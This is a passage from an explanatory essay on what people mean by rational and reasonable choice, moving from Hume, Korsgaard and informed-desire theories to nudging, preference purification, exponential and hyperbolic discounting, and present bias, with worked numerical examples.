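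In one task, participants sorted objects that had nothing to do with social life. Whether they applied a rule or went by overall similarity depended partly on whether they were asked to decide "rationally" or "reasonably". For example, someone sorting furniture by the number of legs would separate a three-legged chair from the other chairs, while someone going by overall similarity would keep them together. No one gains or loses from how the objects are sorted, so differences in selfishness can't explain the effect. Perhaps people mainly associate "rational" with applying a rule or doing a calculation, and associate it with self-interest when the calculation is about money because a player's own payoff is the easiest thing to calculate.

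### Economists and everyone else

In these studies, many ordinary speakers associate "rational" with logic, calculation and getting the most for oneself, and use "reasonable" for good sense in dealing with other people. This suggests that it is too simple to say that economists use "rational" for consistency while everyone else uses it for good sense and concern for the future. Economists use the word more broadly than these speakers do when they say that a rational person may prefer to give everything away. But an economist who moves from "rational" to "self-interested", as Chris House seemed to, is closer to ordinary usage than to the formal definition.

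Grossmann and colleagues also found this association outside North America when they repeated the description task and the dictator game in Pakistan with bank employees, street merchants, and villagers who lived mostly by barter. Overall, participants again expected more generosity from a reasonable person than from a rational one. The difference was clear among the merchants and villagers, but among the bank employees it was small enough to be due to chance. More educated participants were less likely to expect the reasonable person to give more.

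*Metajudgment*, a review of research on people's beliefs about good judgment in several societies, finds that these standards are largely the same across cultures. They vary more within individuals, who apply different standards in different situations. For example, the same woman may want her accountant to be rational and her landlord to be reasonable. It is therefore risky to ask what a speaker means by good judgment without saying what the judgment is about.

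Sidgwick may also have been right about his own time. His book was first published in 1874, before economists built their theories around a rational agent. Grossmann and colleagues think people may have absorbed the economists' idea of maximising preferences since then. Their figures can't confirm this because they don't track changes in the word's meaning.

### Does a rational person wait?

These findings don't show whether people think a rational person is far-sighted. In a single dictator game, all the money changes hands at once, so a selfish player who cares about the next ten years keeps as much as one who cares only about today. When people say that a rational dictator would keep more, they could have either kind of player in mind. The two-round prisoner's dilemma is a slightly better test, because a player can react to what happened in the first round, but she still has no long-run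 future to protect.

In an experiment more directly about time, the philosophers Latham, Miller and Norton (2023, *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*) asked people to imagine a ten-year space voyage on which a machine serves bland food every day except one. On that day it serves either their favourite meal or the one they most dislike. Participants chose between getting this meal tomorrow and getting it in a year.

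People often have good reasons to want something sooner. They might not live to enjoy it later, or their tastes might change. To remove these reasons, the researchers told participants that they would certainly survive, that the machine never failed, and that it would adjust the meal to their tastes on the day. Someone who cares equally about every part of her life should then have no preference about the date.

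| | Prefers tomorrow | Prefers in a year | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite meal | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Most disliked meal | 49% | 33% | 18% |

Fewer than one in five people had no preference in either case. A majority were near-biased about the good meal, but only a third were near-biased about the bad one, and about half wanted to get it over with. (The researchers had to exclude 245 of their 460 participants, mostly for failing questions that checked their attention or understanding, so the people who remained may have been unusually careful.)

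The participants' preferences don't show that most people reject Sidgwick's notion of rationality. Someone can prefer to have her favourite meal tomorrow while thinking that it makes no sense to care when she has it. The two meals were also equally good. In a passage that Latham and colleagues quote, Sidgwick says that most people understand the principle as a rule against preferring a smaller present good to a greater future one, allowing for differences in certainty. A person who wants the *same* meal sooner hasn't broken that rule. Those who chose to have the bad meal tomorrow may have wanted to avoid a year of dreading it. Dread is unpleasant in itself, so they could want to avoid it and still care equally about every part of their lives.

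Near bias also depends on the kind of event. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*, compared the meals with events that the astronaut would never experience, such as winning a community prize back on Earth. People had a stronger preference for the meals to happen soon than for the other events to happen soon, and many showed no near bias at all.

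Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, replaced the meals with a pill that causes three days of intense pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness, either tomorrow or in five months. They too asked people what they would prefer. They question whether experiments like theirs isolate a concern with timing, since participants may still have doubts about what will happen and how good or bad it will be.

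Clarke et al. report that people overwhelmingly judge that they *ought* to prefer a bad experience to be in the past rather than equally far in the future. They also asked about good experiences, experiences of unequal size, and what other people ought to prefer. Asking the same questions about tomorrow and next year would test Sidgwick's claim much better than another survey of preferences.

Knowing whether ordinary speakers consider near bias rational would be useful because the experts disagree. Most philosophers think it is irrational, while economists usually allow it as long as a person's preferences stay consistent over time. Philosophers also still appeal to common sense on this question. Podgorski (2025) writes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that some ways of caring about time seem rational by common sense and others don't, though the difference is surprisingly hard to justify.

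Researchers could test this by describing the two shopkeepers, the far-sighted egoist who refunds his regular customer and the myopic egoist who refuses. They could ask some people how rational each man is, and others how reasonable. If people call the myopic man irrational, Sidgwick was right about the word. If they call him rational but foolish, ordinary speakers value foresight without counting it as part of rationality.

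## Whether reason can criticise what a person wants

Anyone who calls the myopic shopkeeper foolish but not irrational can cite Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason "to prefer even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

The word "acknowledg'd" matters because it limits Hume's claim to people who know which option is better for them. He was talking about a woman who knows that £50 next week would be better for her than £10 today and still wants the £10 more. A woman who takes the £10 because she has forgotten that she could have the £50 has made a mistake about the facts.

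Hume distinguishes beliefs from passions, his word for desires and emotions. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion doesn't represent anything. Hume wrote that his anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. Since reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, it can't conflict with a passion directly. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and when they act on it by choosing means that won't achieve the end, though he thought that even then the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

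Hume's view gives egoists no special support, because he applied it to unselfish preferences too. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

Hume wasn't recommending these preferences, either. He observed that people often knowingly act against their own interest, and he regarded "strength of mind", in which calm passions prevail over violent ones, as a virtue. He could therefore criticise an imprudent person's character, though not her reasoning.

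Hume also thought people mistake prudence for reason because the two feel alike. A calm desire, such as a general wish for one's own good, causes so little disturbance that we know it mainly by its effects, and reasoning feels much the same. This would explain why the people Grossmann and colleagues questioned described rational people as calm and unemotional, though the simpler idea that calm people reason better would explain it too.

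### Means, ends and consistency

Philosophers often trace the instrumental theory of rationality to Hume. On this theory, reason requires people to take the means to their ends but gives no grounds for criticising the ends. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defines instrumental rationality as using suitable means to get what you want.

Hume himself claimed only that when people discover that an action won't get them what they want, they stop wanting to do it. By his two tests, someone who knows the means to her end and still fails to take them hasn't broken a rule of reason, because she has made no false judgement.

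Economic rationality is different again. Here is how the three views apply to four women, each with a bad tooth.

| Woman | Hume's two tests | Instrumental theory | Consistent preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to save the tooth and wrongly believes that clove oil will do it | False judgement | Mistaken about the means | No fault |
| Intends to save the tooth, knows that only a dentist can do it, and doesn't intend to go | No fault | Irrational | No fault |
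| Prefers the dentist to clove oil, clove oil to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the dentist | No fault | No fault in itself | Irrational |
| Knows that losing the tooth would be worse for her, but cares more about a free afternoon | No fault | No fault | No fault |

If the woman in the second row stays at home, an economist will usually infer that she prefers having a bad tooth to seeing a dentist, which is a consistent preference. An instrumentalist could use the money pump argument against the woman in the third row, but an economist would use the same argument.

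Podgorski points out that a Humean, who thinks there are no reasons for preferences, can still criticise preferences that conflict with each other.

The woman in the last row knowingly prefers her lesser good. To call her irrational, we need a standard for ends.

Some philosophers and economists think the instrumental theory already supplies one, because it directs each of us to satisfy our own desires as fully as possible overall. Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that this is a mistake. The woman may have to give up a free afternoon she wants in order to satisfy her desires as fully as possible overall. So overall satisfaction is a further end that can conflict with her other ends, and a principle about means can't require her to put it first.

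The usual way to avoid this problem is to say that she doesn't *really* want the free afternoon. Korsgaard compares two cases in which we might say this kind of thing. If someone is about to drink white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, we are right to tell him that he doesn't really want to drink it. But a heroin addict who wants heroin knows what he is taking. According to Korsgaard, when we say that he doesn't really want it, we mean that it is irrational for him to want it, and that is a view about ends. If this is correct, prudence needs a defence of its own, because we can't derive it from the rule that people should take the means to whatever they want.

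### Can there be a duty to take the means?

Korsgaard also thinks that the instrumental theory can't stand alone. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends that they are required to have. The argument goes roughly like this, using the woman who intends to save her tooth but doesn't go to the dentist:

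1. It must be possible to violate a requirement. If people always took what they saw to be the means to their ends, "take the means" would describe them without guiding them.
2. Suppose a person's end is whatever she wants most at the moment. When the woman stays at home, staying at home is what she wants most. Saving the tooth is no longer her end, so she hasn't failed to take the means to it.
3. To call her irrational, we have to say that saving the tooth is still her end even though she now wants something else more.
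4. The fact that she used to want it most can't explain why it still binds her. It can bind her only if it is worth pursuing, whatever she happens to want now.

An instrumentalist can accept the first three steps and reject the last. Intending something is different from wanting it most. The woman may still plan to save her tooth, and may have told her husband that she will, while the thought of the drill keeps her at home. Like the person who intended to buy groceries but not to get on the bike, she has attitudes that don't fit together. She could fix this by going to the dentist or by giving up on the tooth. So the requirement is to take the means *or* drop the end, and it can apply to her even if the end is worthless.

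Examples of people with bad ends seem to support this reply. A burglar who knows that he needs a crowbar and doesn't bother to bring one is bad at pursuing his own ends. It would be odd to say that he escapes this criticism because burglary isn't worth doing. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, thinks that an account of instrumental reason should make sense of the kind of skill the burglar lacks, which Wallace calls cleverness.

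Korsgaard could answer that the reply makes it too easy to be rational. Someone who drops each of her plans as soon as it becomes unpleasant is never incoherent, but she never finishes anything. If something is wrong with her, it must be that some of those plans were worth keeping. A strict instrumentalist has to say that she is feeble but not irrational. The disagreement is therefore about whether reason allows people to abandon an end just because they no longer feel like pursuing it.

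*Against All Reason?* offers a more radical reply. It argues that a satisfactory instrumental rule must be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow and are also able to break. It finds that some versions of the rule meet one of these conditions, but none, including Korsgaard's, meets both. Someone who bases reasons on desires can then take a position close to Hume's starting point and deny that there is any such rule, which removes the premise Korsgaard's argument depends on.

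The instrumentalist's first reply seems good enough to explain what is wrong with the burglar. Korsgaard's argument works better against someone who infers a person's ends from her choices, as a revealed preference theorist does. He could never find that she had failed to pursue her ends, because he would conclude from whatever she did that she had different ones.

### What an informed person would want

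Some philosophers take a middle position. They think we can criticise what a person wants without telling her what is worth wanting, by asking what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed one way to criticise desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available information that bears on a desire, relying on facts and logic but not on value judgements. The desire is rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man's fear of all dogs might fade if he thought often enough about how few of them bite.

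Peter Railton proposed a related account of a person's good in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie who knows all about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, and reasons without error. The improved Lonnie knows that clear fluids would soon make the actual Lonnie feel better, even though they wouldn't appeal to him now. He would therefore want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and on Railton's account that makes them good for the actual Lonnie.

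The question is what the adviser would want *for Lonnie as he is*. The adviser isn't ill and may not want a drink. He also doesn't need a doctor's advice, since he already knows everything a doctor could say, but he would probably want Lonnie to get that advice.

Hume could have criticised Lonnie's craving if it rested on a false belief that milk would settle his stomach. Railton's test also applies when there is no false belief, as when Lonnie wants milk only because it reminds him of home. But neither Brandt's test nor Railton's guarantees that an informed person will be prudent. If the woman with the bad tooth vividly imagined losing the tooth and still preferred her free afternoon, Brandt would have to call her preference rational.

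A well-known objection is that no single adviser could compare very different lives. Lonnie's two drinks are easy to compare because both fit into the same life. But suppose a young woman from an Amish community is deciding whether to stay there or move to a city. Her adviser would need to know what each life would be like for her. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that the experience of an Amish life may include not knowing what the rest of society has to offer. An adviser who remembers living in a city can't have that experience.

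Even if the adviser could live one life, forget it, live the other, and then remember both, she would still compare them as a person with a particular character. She might remember the Amish life as dull if she were adventurous, or the city as empty if she were devout. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an informed person's traits would shape her judgement in this way. If we give the adviser whatever character makes the comparison easiest, it is no longer clear why the young woman should accept the adviser's verdict.

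Brandt and Railton's defenders could accept an incomplete ranking. The adviser may be sure that either life is better than prison without being able to say which of the two is better. This preserves the verdict about Lonnie's milk, but it gives no answer to some of the large decisions people most want advice about.

### The cafeteria

Economists have a similar problem when people's choices depend on details that don't seem to matter. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it back, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, whatever time the snack would arrive. Letting such things affect a choice seems irrational, but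 that doesn't show which valuation of the mug is correct, or whether the workers should have an apple or a Mars bar.

In a 2003 paper and in their book *Nudge* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever is displayed most prominently. The director can't give them what they would choose anyway, because that depends on how she arranges the food. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should choose the arrangement that makes the customers best off. If she puts the fruit at the front, people who want cake can still take it.

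To avoid imposing her own tastes, the director should aim to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Thaler say that people often make bad decisions they would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. So the director has to work out what her customers would choose under those conditions, which economists call preference purification. Railton similarly asks what the improved Lonnie would want.

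Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification treats a human being as a consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, though they don't claim that anyone believes this literally. They say purification works only if a person's choices would become consistent once we removed the errors, and they see no good reason to expect this.

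Suppose a customer, Joe, chooses cake or fruit according to which is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health, how much he would enjoy the cake, and that the position of a dish doesn't affect its value. But these facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment should count for more on this occasion. If they don't, he has no preference between the two, although he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. He makes no error of reasoning if he takes it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

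If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit. That preference wouldn't tell the director what Joe himself already preferred.

Psychologists can also explain Joe's choices without assuming that he has a hidden ranking. Displaying the cake prominently draws Joe's attention to its attractions, so he gives them more weight. Infante and colleagues say that calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to this explanation. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, people with complicated energy tariffs often pay more than they need to for the same electricity. Price is an obvious standard for judging that choice, but no similar standard exists for choosing between cake and fruit.

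### Joe at the mirror

Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by filling in Joe's story. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but at the counter he would also have regretted bringing too little money and having to settle for the cheaper fruit. Hausman therefore needs a reason to treat the regret at the mirror as the one that shows what Joe really wants. This is a good reply if Joe's regrets are evenly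 balanced, but Hausman's evidence seems stronger if Joe regrets the cake for weeks and would have forgotten the fruit by evening.

Hausman also suggested finding out people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. But for some pairs of options, asking people to choose between them gives a different ranking from asking people to put a price on each, and neither method is obviously biased.

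The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defended Sunstein and Thaler differently in a February 2015 email exchange with Sugden, published in Sugden (2024), *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Kahneman wrote that people have preferences about the contexts in which they choose, and that most would say they express their "true self" better when they are calm and have time to think. So Joe, not the director, decides which of his choices counts.

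Kahneman gave the example of people who have lost either a theatre ticket or cash of the same value, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. When he and his colleagues asked about the lost ticket first and the lost cash second, people often switched from not buying to buying. In the opposite order, people said they would buy and didn't change their minds. Kahneman inferred that people saw their answer about the cash as closer to what they really wanted, though he called the study informal.

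He also admitted that the true self sometimes has no answer. People gave conflicting answers to a question about saving lives, depending on whether it mentioned lives saved or lives lost, and were "dumbfounded" when they saw the conflict. He didn't mind such gaps, and thought Sugden worried too much about consistency.

Sugden pointed out that Kahneman had criticised a similar assumption in 1996. The economist Charles Plott had suggested that people have consistent preferences that they discover through practice. Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational choice as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain the exceptions. Sugden and his colleagues later tested Plott's idea and found that people often still violated expected utility theory after repeated practice with real rewards. Kahneman replied that he wasn't making Plott's assumption, because the preferences he had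 in mind weren't rational in the classic sense, "only less unreasonable than some alternatives".

Sugden accepted that the remaining disagreement was largely about facts. He doubted that people have stable opinions about which context reveals their true self. Researchers could test this by asking people like Joe, both at the counter and at the mirror, which of the two choices they would rather live by. If people gave the same answer in both places, Kahneman would have a good case for respecting it. If their answers differed between the two places, researchers would still have to decide which answer to respect.

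### Preferences that people have not yet formed

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. In the second, they have a self-control problem, and a nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, they would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose health insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but she would have liked an expensive plan just as much if she had started with that. Sunstein accepts that in such cases, people's own judgement of what makes them better off doesn't identify a single best policy.

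This is a large concession, because Joe could be like Mary. Sunstein can still say that Joe has a self-control problem, but he then needs evidence that Joe wants to resist the cake. In a rejoinder, Sugden argues that *Nudge* is persuasive partly because it switches between two meanings of "as judged by themselves".

Other writers try to keep part of Sunstein and Thaler's approach. Abrahamson (2024) argues that even if true preferences sometimes depend on context, economists needn't altogether stop using them to evaluate policies. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences and defends a different standard for judging when people choose badly.

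In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) gives a version of the objection that doesn't depend on psychology. Thoma thinks the inner agent is implausible, but that defenders of purification don't need one. They can say that purified preferences are those a person *ought* to have, given everything she cares about. Thoma grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but objects that there may be many ways to make someone's preferences consistent, and no reason to favour one over the others.

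Suppose you are choosing between two flats. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky, but close to nature. You prefer the small flat after a bad journey to work, and the large one when the estate agent has pictures of forests on the wall. Consistency requires you to settle on a ranking, but the rules of rationality and your vague wishes may not determine which one. Until you settle on one, there may be no fact about which flat is better for you by your own standards. In that case, better evidence wouldn't help an economist discover your preference, because you don't have one yet.

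Thoma sees two ways out. One is for economists to accept that some options have no ranking. A framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which Thoma (2021) had already defended against Sugden's criticisms, allows for this. Economists first discard choices the person made when their reasoning was impaired. They then count one option as better than another only if the person's choice between them doesn't depend on irrelevant conditions. If Joe always takes a fresh apple over a bruised one, the fresh apple is better for him. If his choice between cake and fruit changes with the display, the framework may not rank them.

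Alternatively, economists can adopt a more objective idea of welfare, though this means deferring less to people's own judgement. The cafeteria director may find this tempting, since she has to put something at the front. She could choose fruit because it is healthier and health is good for Joe, regardless of how much he values it. She may well be right, but then she is criticising what Joe wants and not just helping him get it.

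## Discounting the future in economics

Economists who don't tell Joe whether to want cake or fruit usually don't tell him how much to care about next year either. They describe his concern for the future with a single number, the discount factor, and check whether his choices over time are consistent.

### Samuelson's formula

Paul Samuelson published the standard model in a five-page article in 1937. In the form that most economists use today, the total utility of a plan, as a person sees it now, is:

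U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is the person's utility this year, u₁ is next year's, and so on, and δ (delta) is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, a unit of utility next year counts as 0.9 of a unit now, and a unit the year after counts as 0.81. Economists call this exponential discounting because each year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, so the weights follow an exponential curve. Samuelson treated time as continuous and wrote the sum as an integral, J = ∫ U(x)e^(−πt) dt, where x is the person's flow of income at time t and π is the discount rate. The two formulas discount at the same rate when δ equals e^(−π).

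Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson studied choices over time mainly to measure how much utility people get from extra income, which a ranking of options alone can't reveal. Suppose a woman has £200 to spend over two years, earns no interest and has a discount factor of 0.9. If she spends £110 this year and £90 next year, an economist can infer that an extra pound is worth 0.9 times as much to her when she is spending £110 as when she is spending £90.

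Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind. He also wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed", so he wasn't prescribing how people should live. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), economists still adopted the model almost at once, both to describe how people behave and to judge public policies. They liked its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

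That simplicity depends on strong assumptions. Because the model values each period separately and then adds up the values, someone who uses it can't prefer a steady life to one with large ups and downs if both have the same discounted total. Having eaten Italian food last night also can't affect her choice between Italian and Thai tonight.

### Discounting the refund

The shopkeeper with the broken kettle could pay £30 now to gain £5 a year for ten years. Suppose he spends each pound when it arrives and always gets one unit of utility from it. His decision then depends on his discount factor.

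| Yearly discount factor | Value now of £5 a year for ten years | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £50 | Refunds |
| 0.95 | About £38 | Refunds |
| 0.9 | About £29 | Refuses |
| 0.8 | About £18 | Refuses |

All four versions of him are equally selfish and equally consistent. They differ only in how much they care about later years.

A low discount factor can have several causes. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for caring less about a later consequence for any reason, and "time preference" for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Economists often call the second "pure time preference" to avoid ambiguity.

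Risk is the most obvious reason for discounting that isn't a pure time preference. If there is a 5% chance each year that the customer will move away for good, the shopkeeper can expect about £38 from her even if he cares equally about every year of his life. The Scottish economist John Rae noticed in 1834 that people in dangerous occupations and unhealthy climates saved little. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals", he wrote. They may have cared about their old age as much as anyone and saved little because they were less likely to reach it.

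Growing wealth is another reason. If the shopkeeper expects to be rich in ten years, he can expect £5 to add less to his welfare then than it would now. Tastes change too, and a parent who expects a child to lose interest in a toy has a good reason to value it less as a present for next year. In both cases the later benefit is smaller, so the formula should reflect these reasons in u, the utility of the benefit when it arrives, not in δ.

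Bank interest is another reason to refuse the refund. At a rate of 12%, even a perfectly patient shopkeeper would refuse, because he could deposit his £30 and withdraw £5.31 a year for ten years, which is more than the customer would bring him.

The economist William Stanley Jevons tried to separate these reasons in 1871. He multiplied the utility of a future pleasure by its probability and by a third number that reflected only its distance in time. He thought a person of "perfect good sense and foresight" would leave the third number out. Samuelson's followers kept the third number without asking whether it was sensible.

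### Consistent and reckless

Suppose a woman has a discount factor of 0.5 *per week*. She values 100 units of welfare four weeks from now at 100 × 0.5⁴ = 6.25 units today, so she would rather have 10 units today, and she might well spend her rent money on a party. She values a million units a year from now at less than a billionth of a unit today.

Yet her plans never reverse, so an economist who tests only for consistency would find no fault with them. Offered a choice today between 10 units on 1 June and 100 units on 29 June, she chooses the 10. She makes the same choice on 1 June, because both waits have shortened by the same amount, which multiplies both values by the same number.

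In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), Callender disagrees with writers who associate exponential discounting with good character, because an exponential discounter can care about little beyond the present and can plan a path to certain ruin. Callender also doubts that such a person would have no regrets. Someone who spends a fortune in one weekend may regret it on Monday, since pleasures tend to lose their value for us once they are over. The standard model ignores this because it deals only with the future.

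Researchers still conflate steep discounting with inconsistent discounting. Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026), in *Time's Influence*, review 78 empirical studies of present bias. They define it as a tendency to prefer immediate rewards to future ones, even much larger ones, and treat it as a departure from the consistent preferences of Samuelson's model. But the woman with the weekly discount factor of 0.5 fits that definition even though her preferences are consistent.

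Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed such a consistent person in their theory of rational addiction, published in 1988. In their model, past smoking lowers a smoker's welfare and makes the next cigarette worth more to her. She foresees both effects and smokes only if the pleasure outweighs the discounted harm, so people who discount steeply are more likely to become addicted. Economists can test this model, far-fetched as it sounds. If the government announces a tobacco tax for next year, a far-sighted smoker should cut down now, because today's cigarettes will make her want more of next year's expensive ones. A smoker who never looks ahead would not cut down until the price rose. In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found that Americans did smoke less when future prices were higher.

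Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi pointed out in 2001 that smokers who cut down before a cigarette tax takes effect aren't necessarily consistent. A smoker could look ahead in this way and still smoke more than she had planned to. Economists need a different discount function to describe her.

### Plans that reverse

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later if everything turns out as expected. He found that this generally happens only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. He called this "the harmony case". The person weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957, and so confirms the old plan when 1957 comes.

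Strotz's result applies to discounting based on distance from the present, not on the date itself. A person might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, however far off the day is. But if he values it more just because the day is getting closer, his plans for it may change.

Psychologists who studied animals and people concluded that both discount future rewards roughly hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. In a simple version, the value of a reward is its size divided by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. If t is in days and k is 0.2, then 110 tomorrow is worth about 92, which is less than 100 today. But 110 in 31 days is worth about 15.3, while 100 in 30 days is worth about 14.3.

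Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a formula that is easier to work with:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The extra number β (beta) is a weight on everything in the future. If β is 1, this is Samuelson's model, and if it is below 1, the person has present bias. In a simple example with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, a person values all future days equally but values today more.

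| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 110 | What she prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 today or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 77 | 100 today |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 70 | 77 | 110 in 31 days |
| The second choice again, when day 30 comes | 100 | 77 | 100 at once |

She plans to wait for the 110, but when day 30 arrives she takes the 100. She has learned nothing new and no accident has happened, so the only change is that day 30 is now the present.

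### Naive and sophisticated planners

A present-biased person's behavior depends on whether she anticipates her bias. Economists call her naive if she expects to stick to her plans and sophisticated if she correctly predicts that she won't.

Suppose a woman has to mend a leaking roof within four weekends, and the job grows as the leak gets worse. Each hour of work lowers her utility by one unit, and she gives anything after the current weekend a weight of 0.7.

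| Weekend | Hours of work | How next weekend's work looks to her now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 |
| 2 | 13 | 17 × 0.7 = 11.9 |
| 3 | 17 | 23 × 0.7 = 16.1 |
| 4 | 23 | Too late |

If she is naive, she puts the job off on the first weekend because 9.1 is less than 10, and she intends to do it on the second. She puts it off again on the second and third weekends and ends up working for 23 hours.

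If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards from the end. She knows that on the third weekend she would put the job off and face 23 hours on the fourth. So on the second weekend she compares 13 hours now with 23 hours in two weeks, which look like 16.1, and she does the work. On the first weekend she foresees this and rests, because 13 hours next week look like 9.1. Because of her foresight, she works ten hours less than the naive woman, but still three hours more than if she had done the job on the first weekend.

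Strotz called this approach "consistent planning" because she chooses the best plan among those she will actually carry out. She could do better by precommitment, which means restricting her future choices or attaching a penalty to them. A week before the first weekend, all four weekends lie in the future and get the same weight, so she wants to do the job on the first. She can promise a friend that, if she hasn't started by then, she will do something as unpleasant as an hour's work. Resting that weekend then counts as 9.1 + 1 = 10.1 hours of work, against 10 for the repair, so she does the repair.

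Strotz opened his paper with a quotation from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his men to tie him up so that he can't obey the Sirens. He also described people who joined Christmas clubs, which paid little interest but held their savings until December. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie mentions Alfred Marshall's older observation that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, even when they could have bought a larger stock for home more cheaply.

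Laibson argued that ordinary investments can serve the same purpose. Like the goose that laid golden eggs, a pension or a house brings large benefits over time, but its owner loses a lot by trying to get them all at once. At the end of 1994, over two-thirds of the domestic assets of American households were hard to turn into cash. People had other reasons to hold these assets, such as tax relief and somewhere to live, but if some also wanted protection from themselves, easier credit could leave them worse off. This would be odd in Samuelson's model, where a consistent person who is certain about the future gains nothing from having fewer options.

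People don't seem to buy much precommitment, though we might expect them to if present bias is common. Laibson (2018) lists this as "the commitment puzzle". Strotz thought the explanation was uncertainty. A woman who locks up her savings to prevent a binge can't use them to repair a broken boiler. Another possible explanation is that some people are naive about their present bias, so they see no need for a lock.

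### Measuring impatience

Most researchers measure discounting by offering people money. In a common pattern that Richard Thaler reported in 1981, people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. An exponential discounter can't have both preferences.

Cohen, Ericson and colleagues explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* (2016) why choices about money are a poor test of time preference. The model is about when people enjoy things, but few people consume a payment the moment they receive it. A patient woman might take the $100 now because she has an expensive debt to pay off. In a 2014 literature search, they found 222 papers on measuring time preferences, more than 60% of which used choices between earlier and later money. In almost all cases, measures of time preference and self-control explained less than 5% of the differences between people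 in real behaviour that involves trade-offs between now and later.

A better test uses something people experience when they receive it and, unlike money, can't save for later. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, asks whether you would like a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute one in an hour, then offers the same choice with both massages delayed by a week.

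In an experiment published in 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students chose in advance and then again on the first date, when some of the work was due immediately. The second time, they assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had planned. The researchers estimated a β of about 0.9 for work, compared with about 0.97 for money. When they offered students a free way to make their earlier decisions more binding, 59% took it, but hardly anyone would pay much for it.

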